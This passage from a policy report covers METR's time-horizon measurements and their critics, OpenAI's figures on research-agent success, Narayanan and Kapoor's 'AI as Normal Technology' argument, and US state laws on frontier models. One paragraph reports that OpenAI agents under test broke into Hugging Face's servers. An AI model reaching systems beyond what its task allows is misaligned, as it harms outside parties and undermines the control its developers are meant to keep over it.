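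Models looked less capable on METR's new open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who had called the dangers described in the 2023 pause letter speculative, welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results.

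Designing an evaluation requires judging what is worth finding out, and laboratories have no automatic score for training models in that judgment. METR chose these tasks because they matter for automating AI research. The need for such judgment also weakens any forecast that extrapolates the time horizon to the point where models replace researchers, since a model could finish month-long programming projects and still be poor at choosing which projects to pursue.

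### Proofs and break-ins

Mathematics is much easier to check than judgment, because a computer can verify a proof line by line if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly nine decades. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports the claim based on the company's statement alone.

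A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, appeared in November, credited to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Zvi Mowshowitz first called it "a claimed Lean proof" in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, then treated it as established in *AI #196*. By then Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

If Lean accepts a proof, every step follows from the ones before. People still have to check that the final statement is the intended theorem and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't, which is easier with the shorter version. Each problem carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. By that standard, neither claim can be settled before late 2028. If even one holds up, it would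 mean that benchmark questions had long since stopped measuring the best models' mathematical ability.

A computer attack is also easy to check, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as meeting the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its safety framework. It also calls Astra and its sister model Sol its most capable releases for cybersecurity work. Mowshowitz quotes both statements from the system card, the document on testing and safeguards that OpenAI publishes with a model. But a company's rating of its own model shows only that the model has met a threshold, not how fast capabilities are growing. To calculate that rate, outsiders would need the results of repeated tests on the same tasks.

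### Objections to the scale

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or threaten humanity. He emphasizes differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself had listed. A program scores every task, so no task can depend on taste or a sensible compromise. Models don't have to work with or against anyone, few tasks involve a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that the human completion times come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people close to METR.

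METR had partly anticipated the first complaint by sorting its tasks by messiness, and the trend looked similar in each group, though noisier. It also tested the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of tasks based on real software problems, and found a doubling time of under three months. METR attributes some of that speed to how human times were estimated for that set. These checks make it less likely that the trend comes from a few artificial puzzles, but they don't answer Witkin's wider point, because SWE-bench problems are also software work with automatic scoring.

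The complaint about human times mostly concerns the level of the curve. If every timing were twice too long, every horizon would be twice too long and the doubling time would not change. A LessWrong author who goes by ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable:

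- An error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Counting the attempts that people failed would raise them by 28% to 47%, because a task that defeats many people is harder than the successful timings suggest.

If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the human times for those tasks are misleadingly short, and its estimates of the newest models' horizons are too low. The true doubling time would then be shorter than METR reports, whereas most critics suspect it is longer. Nobody outside METR has the data to test for this bias.

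More basically, a test can rank two models without showing how far apart they are. One more point on a benchmark may reflect a small improvement or a large one, depending on which questions are at that level. This leaves no firm answer to questions such as whether progress is speeding up, because stretching one part of the scale can turn a steady rise into an acceleration.

Nguyen and Fithian found such a distortion in METR's data. They used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming that it rises evenly with each doubling. Between 2 and 30 minutes the line is nearly flat, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for a model than a three-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart. Their version predicted held-out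 results better than METR's on all 12 measures they tried.

The correction matters most for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from GPT-4's generation, and makes almost no difference for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and the results corresponded almost perfectly to METR's published horizons. They do not dispute the exponential growth. But the tasks of a week or more that METR has now added could contain another flat stretch, which would make a modest improvement look like a large jump.

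The lack of an even scale may matter less to regulators than to forecasters. A rule on cyberattacks depends on whether a model can break into a hospital's network, and regulators can find that out with a ranking and a few well-chosen tests, without anyone agreeing on how much "more capable" one model is than another.

### Success on real research tasks

The best test of whether METR's horizons apply to ordinary work comes from the laboratories' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) was the first detailed account. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at tasks set by its researchers, and to sort the tasks by how long a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

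OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same report, as given in the Russian article and in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broad categories and others are single activities.

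| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

Model-serving code ranks last, even though coding is supposed to be what models do best. Production software has to fit into a large existing system and keep working, whereas a METR task starts without one and ends once the scoring program has run.

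In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these reports and a similar chart from Google to argue that benchmark horizons do not describe real work. He put the 80% horizon on actual research tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Horizons estimated from the models' ECI scores were about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. Naam added that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

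As Naam acknowledges, part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and someone who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, OpenAI's gap shrinks from 33-fold to about 3-fold, and would close in around six months on METR's current trend.

With exponential growth, even the uncorrected gap amounts to a fairly short delay. METR observed in 2025 that a tenfold measurement error would change its forecasts by only about two years. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of growth. This argument holds only if real-world horizons grow as fast as the benchmark's, and Naam denies that they do.

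OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Two points are enough to draw a curve like METR's, but not to test whether it fits. If each band is represented by its middle length (2.8 and 5.7 hours), OpenAI's 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October. It doubles every five months, which is not far from METR's pace. The 80% horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. Estimating the 80% horizon requires extending the curve well below the lengths of the tasks used to draw it, but the October result is close to Naam's figure of 16 minutes.

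Naam seems to be right about work that only has to succeed most of the time, but much less right about progress in general. Agents have become far more likely to complete a half-day task, but only a little more dependable on a short one. The improvement on half-day tasks is very useful to someone who can check the result and try again, but much less useful to a hospital or a bank that needs the job done correctly the first time.

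Both readings also depend on which tasks researchers give their agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its staff delegate. Success rates could rise without a better model if staff learn what an agent does well and send it more of that work. They could also fall despite a better model if staff come to trust it with harder problems of the same length. METR avoids this problem by using a fixed suite of tasks, though these are not tasks that anyone needed done.

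### Where growth is fast

The evidence of rapid progress is strongest for self-contained software tasks that a computer can score. The length of such tasks that models complete half the time has doubled about every four or five months since GPT-4, and probably faster in the past year. Re-analysis has changed the estimated task lengths considerably but the doubling time very little. The ECI is consistent with this, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, again on easily checked tasks.

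OpenAI's success on half-day tasks in its own research at least roughly doubled in seven months, but it started low and the gains were very uneven. That is faster than any legislature usually moves. The estimate is OpenAI's own, made with its own classifier, and it covers work by people who are unusually good at using agents.

There is no reliable estimate of how fast models are improving at most other work. A time horizon is meaningful only where the time a task takes people predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which it predicted success poorly, one on understanding video and one on a broad range of paid work. Models may be improving quickly at such tasks, but a doubling time measured on software tasks isn't evidence that they are. METR's November tests provide one measurement of judgment, on which models scored below people, and estimating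 a trend will require at least one more.

This unevenness affects which risks regulators should expect to arrive early. Finding a software flaw and writing a program to exploit it has a clear test of success, so reinforcement learning can improve models at it, and METR's chart describes that progress fairly well. Making a biological weapon also requires physical laboratory work, where an attempt takes days or weeks to check, and neither METR's horizons nor the ECI measures that work. A government would therefore have good grounds to plan for cyberattacks using a four-month doubling time, but very little evidence for applying the same rate to biological weapons.

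## The argument that slow adoption leaves time to govern (2025 to 2026)

A doubling time describes how fast models improve on tests. In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had called the dangers in the 2023 pause letter speculative, argued that this speed matters much less to policymakers than how fast people start using AI for important work. They made the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely discussed essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

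By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change most of the economy. Narayanan still held this view in a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, where he predicted that AI's effects would take "decades, not months or years".

### From a new model to a changed workplace

The essay separates four stages: inventing a method, building a product, people deciding to use the product, and its spread through society (diffusion). Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. The language model is the invention, and a code editor that runs on it is the product. Some people then use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. The last stage, in which software fits each person's needs, requires many more people to change how they work.

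Narayanan and Kapoor's main premise is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it. A laboratory breakthrough therefore changes little until products, habits and organisations catch up, and several things slow them down.

Safety is one reason adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to check. For example, the hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis.

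Organisations are slow to adopt new technology too. Electricity took nearly 40 years from Thomas Edison's first power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned the whole layout around it. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so a model can't learn it from text.

Learning from real use takes time when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Laws add further delay, for example by requiring regulators to approve a medical device.

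If these limits hold, governments can watch AI enter a field and write rules before most of the harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor still call the slow pace of lawmaking a problem, even if adoption never speeds up. They also accept that very rapid adoption could leave regulators too late to intervene, though in April 2025 they had seen no example of that in highly consequential work.

One objection to the comparison with electricity is that factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild, whereas anyone with a browser can use a new model the day it is released. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". Instant access removes one delay, but people still have to learn what the model is good for and change how they work. How much this slows adoption is an empirical question.

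### Adoption so far

The figures below come from OpenAI's announcements, an August 2026 report by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis that uses the US Census Bureau's business survey, and the 2025 and 2026 editions of McKinsey's company survey, *The state of AI*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 100 million (November 2023) | 800 million (October 2025) |
| US firms using AI | 18% | 22% (eight months later) |
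| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue that are scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 39% (2025) | 37% (2026) |

ChatGPT's weekly users doubled three times in 23 months, about once every eight months. That is close to METR's first estimate of how quickly time horizons were doubling, so consumer adoption roughly kept up with capabilities. The 2025 guide had dismissed a popular chart of ChatGPT's first two months because growth slowed sharply over the following year, but that slowdown turned out to be temporary.

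The guide's account of what those users were doing is better supported. Almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users ran one on any given day. An August 2024 survey similarly found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. Most doctors say they use AI, but that includes software that types up their dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

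Firms are adopting AI more slowly than consumers. If the share of US firms using AI kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, it would reach half in a little under five years. That is well short of decades, but the measure counts any firm that uses AI, however little. McKinsey's figures suggest that even large firms that use agents widely often can't find the benefit in their accounts, though both figures are self-reported.

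Programming is the best place to look for fast effects, because models are very good at it and few laws restrict it. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Writing code was apparently not the bottleneck, since somebody still has to decide what to build, test it, and persuade people to use it. The guide describes this pattern as common, because earlier technologies had already sped up the easy parts of most work. If such bottlenecks survive in programming, they will probably last longer in medicine or law.

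The data support the claim that capabilities reach the economy slowly. They can't yet show whether the process will take ten years or forty, since generative AI has been widely available for only four. They also provide little evidence about harms that don't depend on firms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which can develop without an employer reorganising or a regulator approving the product. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that AI companions and cases of "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot seems to feed a user's delusions, surprised most observers.

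Fast consumer adoption is therefore a good objection to the claim that organisations and law slow diffusion, but only for products that people use on their own. China, for example, issued its rule on AI companions after they had become popular. Organisational limits still apply to AI that approves loans or controls machinery.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. They take the idea from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens. Marchant also co-wrote the 2011 paper on the pacing problem. Resilience means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. Governments can do this without predicting which model will cause the harm.

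Phishing shows why they would put the defences outside the model. An attacker gathers personal details from social media, asks a model for a persuasive email, and uses the password the victim gives away. A marketing department might ask for the same email, so the request alone isn't enough to decide whether the model should refuse. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect against phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. For biological weapons, the equivalent defences would be screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials.

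The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful models in few hands through licences, export controls or a ban on publishing weights. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that this can't last, because the techniques are widely known and the costs keep falling. Nonproliferation also creates single points of failure. If thousands of products run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in that model can exploit all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

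Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical staff in government, would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be normal. The exceptions are open models and competing regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these would help to govern normal AI but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

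They returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They say Thompson agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its risks justify stopping companies from releasing products that are too dangerous.

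They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, puts the burden on companies rather than on the criminals who misuse their products, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. In their view, such restrictions would gain a few months at most before open models caught up. Epoch AI's estimate is only slightly longer, at less than a year. A government that wanted more time would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the publication of research. As a warning, they cite the 1990s, when the US government tried to control encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing it. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

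A few months may still be useful. The same essay accepts that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, so the disagreement with Thompson is partly about how far restrictions should go and how governments should use the time they gain.

The essay acknowledges that governments have neglected resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of these. By contrast, the president alone can order a handful of AI companies to act. This is a serious weakness in the proposal. Slow diffusion was supposed to give ordinary policymaking time to work, but the recommended policy requires more from ordinary policymaking than the restrictions it would replace. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still called resilience "the most neglected component"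 of defences against AI risks. It announced a new research organisation, STABL, which will study resilience.

### Harm without diffusion

The evidence that firms adopt AI slowly is no reassurance about cyberattacks, because a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network doesn't have to retrain staff, redesign a workplace or satisfy a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the May 2026 essay that criminals don't face these obstacles, and say they base their view of misuse on a different argument, about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

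Their evidence on that second question comes from earlier software tools. Long before language models existed, fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, could find flaws far faster than people. Anyone could download them, but they mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems and can repair them. However, a fuzzer generally finds a crash, which a skilled person must then work out how to turn into an attack. An AI agent can do some of that work too, which makes attacks possible for people who lacked the skill.

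Slow adoption can even make matters worse. A hospital that wants to use AI to find and fix its own security flaws faces all the delays the 2025 essay describes, including old equipment, scarce staff and procurement rules, while an attacker faces few of them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't draw this connection, but they say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies will be at real risk, and they expect the transition to be rough without public investment.

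Models used only inside a laboratory pose a more basic problem, because the argument assumes that risk arises at deployment. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that an organisation would not trust a system with important decisions until it had behaved well in less important ones. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had not passed such trials, because OpenAI was still testing them. A government that regulated only the use of AI would have had no rule that covered the incident.

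Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was a failure of ordinary security. Their essay recommends giving a system access only to what its task requires, and an agent under test rarely needs a route to another company's servers. That may be the right remedy, but the laboratory would have to apply it before release, so a rule requiring it would have to cover development.

A laboratory could also use its models to build better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor gave this little space in the 2025 guide because they argued that no amount of redesign by an AI would remove obstacles in the outside world. They acknowledged in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. By July 2026 Narayanan had moved this qualification into the main claim. His conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work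 on?* (2026), defends the framework "unless and until" the trend breaks, for instance through self-improvement. Four months later, the first item on STABL's research agenda was how to measure progress towards self-improvement.

They still make the argument about bottlenecks, and even a sudden advance in a laboratory would not speed up clinical trials. The change affects how much warning governments can expect. A regulator who watches only adoption figures would see nothing unusual until the new models were ready for use.

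### Acting on thin evidence

A separate argument for patience is that rules written early rest on poor evidence. This is one side of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. The other side is that proof may come only after people have been hurt.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the evidence on catastrophic AI risks is unusually weak. A car insurer can estimate the chance of an accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters have no comparable record or model for an AI catastrophe, so they rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such estimates.

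They compare the risk that a powerful AI acts catastrophically against its makers' wishes to the risk from an asteroid that, in early 2025, astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth. That estimate reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones soon settled whether it would hit. If the risk from AI is similar, research could show whether it is real before anyone takes drastic precautions.

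The asteroid analogy leaves out two important differences. Astronomers knew that any impact would come in 2032, so they knew how long they could keep measuring, whereas nobody knows the date by which an AI danger would have to be understood. Also, nobody with an interest in the answer controlled the astronomers' telescopes, but AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI dangers.

Early rules can also misclassify what they regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor object to labelling a whole field such as hiring "high-risk", because reading the text of a scanned application is much less dangerous than deciding whom to reject. The AI Act partly avoids this by exempting systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. But clear rules sometimes speed up adoption. When the US aviation regulator settled the requirements for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots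 rose quickly.

Others accept that the evidence is thin and still want action. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* argues that policymakers will have to decide under uncertainty, because capabilities are changing quickly at a time of geopolitical tension. Fist and Khan write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that it is unclear how much automated research would accelerate AI or how severe the resulting risks would be, but they recommend preparing anyway, partly because the consequences could be so serious.

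Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to monitor how people use AI and require reports of failures, so this disagreement is smaller than it appears. A duty to report would produce the missing evidence if the danger is real, and only some paperwork for companies if it isn't. The dilemma is much harder for a licence or a ban, because wrongly imposing or withholding one has serious consequences. Thin evidence therefore favours starting with light, reversible rules and is only a weak reason to have none.

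### Existing law and regulatory debt

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI is not a legal "wild west", because most high-risk sectors have rules that apply whether or not a product contains AI. The self-driving company Cruise, for example, put cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence, and then fell behind.

General law has also worked in several cases. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, completed a case against DoNotPay, which had to pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. Italy likewise used data protection law in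 its 2023 order against ChatGPT.

In all three cases, a company was clearly responsible for the product. Existing law works much less well when the cause of harm is hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of social media, where researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms affect people and regulators were slow to act. Liability also applies only after the damage is done, so it helps little if the damage is irreversible or exceeds what the company can pay.

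A review in the online legal journal Jotwell notes that the essay's case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on the harms of present-day AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

Ramzanali and Lenhart object to the reliance on old law itself. Their term "regulatory debt" adapts the programming term "technical debt", which means the shortcuts engineers accept to ship a product on time. Each shortcut makes the next change harder, until the team has to stop and rebuild. Governments run up regulatory debt when they stretch laws written for other purposes and industries to cover a new technology.

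The main example is American privacy law. A 1978 act limited federal agencies' access to bank records but not what the banks did with the data. In 1988, after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's video rental history, Congress protected video rental records. When the internet became commercial in the 1990s, the FTC regulated privacy there using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. AI developers now train their models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, so weak rules in those older markets carry over into AI.

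The idea applies better to data and competition than to liability. Contract and negligence law were meant for businesses of every kind, and the Air Canada tribunal did not need to extend either to hold a company to what its website told a customer. Even where the debt is real, an old law may be better than none while legislators work on a new one.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with authority over safety testing, transparency, competition and data. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators, ideally competing with each other, over a single regulator in charge of everything.

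The history of US privacy law also weakens the claim that slow diffusion gives governments time to regulate. Computerised records spread through government and business over the 1960s and 1970s, and the commercial internet followed about twenty years later. Congress had warnings, expert recommendations and far more time than most people expect to have with AI, but it still regulated privacy piecemeal, in response to individual scandals.

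## United States legislation on frontier models (2024 to 2026)

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports or tests before release, but all were still proposals in late November 2026, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The binding rules come from the states, and California made the first serious attempt to enact them.

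### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions on which another company had spent $10 million or more, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

The California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to test their models for safety, send their safety plans to the state attorney general, and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. If such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have held them liable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have put duties on companies that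 rent out computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

The Assembly passed the bill in late August by 49 votes to 15. Elon Musk supported it, while the California congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticised it as harmful to innovation (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024). OpenAI opposed it (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Anthropic, which had obtained amendments, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous" (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). Wiener replied to critics that the cost threshold would exempt most start-ups.

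Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by their cost and size. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model and applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

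These objections conflict, since one faults the bill for covering too little and the other for covering too much. The first had a sound factual basis. DeepSeek's V3, released less than three months later, was trained with about a thirtieth of the compute specified in the bill's threshold. But if small models can also be dangerous, the remedy is to add a rule for them, and the veto left both small and large models uncovered. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz disputed the second objection, arguing that a law on uses lets developers build unsafe systems and then places restrictions on their use that nobody can enforce.

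### Federal attempts to override the states

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order. No federal rule replaced the order's reporting duties for developers.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters then tried and failed to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill.

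On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the administration has to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. A conflict with federal law is hard to show while Congress has passed nothing on the subject. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) still described a successful federal challenge as possible but uncertain.

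The order did not deter the states. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law eight days later, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

### Five state laws

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to study the risks of leading models. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency. The following month, Wiener added the report's ideas to a smaller bill, SB 53, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

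New York's legislature had already passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

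| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Penalties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | Introduced January 2025; signed 29 September 2025; in effect 1 January 2026 |
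| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents; file disclosures with the state | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Introduced March 2025; signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in California | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement | Introduced 24 January 2025 (AI text 11 May 2026); signed 6 July 2026; in effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
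| SB 813 (California) | AI auditors who want the state to recognise their expertise | The state sets criteria by 1 January 2028; recognised auditors report yearly on their methods | Loss of recognition | Introduced 21 February 2025; signed 9 September 2026; in effect 1 January 2027 |
| AB 1405 (California) | AI auditors | Register with the state and stay independent of clients | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | Introduced 21 February 2025; signed 9 September 2026; ban on unregistered audits from 1 January 2029 |

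California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An AI model must contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

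SB 813 and AB 1405 concern the auditors who check AI developers. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives an existing agency the narrower job of deciding which auditors are competent, and expressly does not require developers to hire one. The timing is awkward because Illinois requires its first audits from January 2028, which is the deadline for California to publish its criteria and a year before California's register has to open.

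### How long the laws took

SB 53 took effect 33 full months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, and the RAISE Act will take effect 45 full months after that release. On the same count, the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied after 28 months, and the Commission could enforce them after 40.

Three of the leading METR-tested models listed earlier (o1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5) appeared between GPT-4's release and SB 53's start date. Three more (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra) appeared before the RAISE Act's start date. The real numbers are higher because the list leaves out many strong models, including all of Google's. Measured time horizons had grown about 70-fold from GPT-4's by the time SB 53 took effect, and about 600-fold by the RAISE Act's start date.

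Most of California's delay was political. About 11 months passed before Wiener introduced SB 1047, almost 8 more before the veto, and another 12 before Newsom signed the replacement. The last 3 months were a phase-in period. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026, two years before Illinois will require them.

Once California had a text, other states could copy it quickly. Illinois's SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a predatory lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* dates the first AI text to 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it ten days later by 52 votes to 5, the House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0, and the governor signed it 56 days after the AI text appeared. Illinois moved faster than China, which took four months over its generative AI measures, and did so through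 an elected legislature. Legislators then added an 18-month wait for the most demanding duties.

### Why duties to disclose may age well

Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, describe how it will assess its models and what safeguards it will apply, and follow what it wrote. Because SB 53 doesn't specify which tests a developer must run, the developer can adopt a better test if researchers find one, without waiting for the legislature. If a 2023 law had required tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, that requirement would have lost most of its value within two years.

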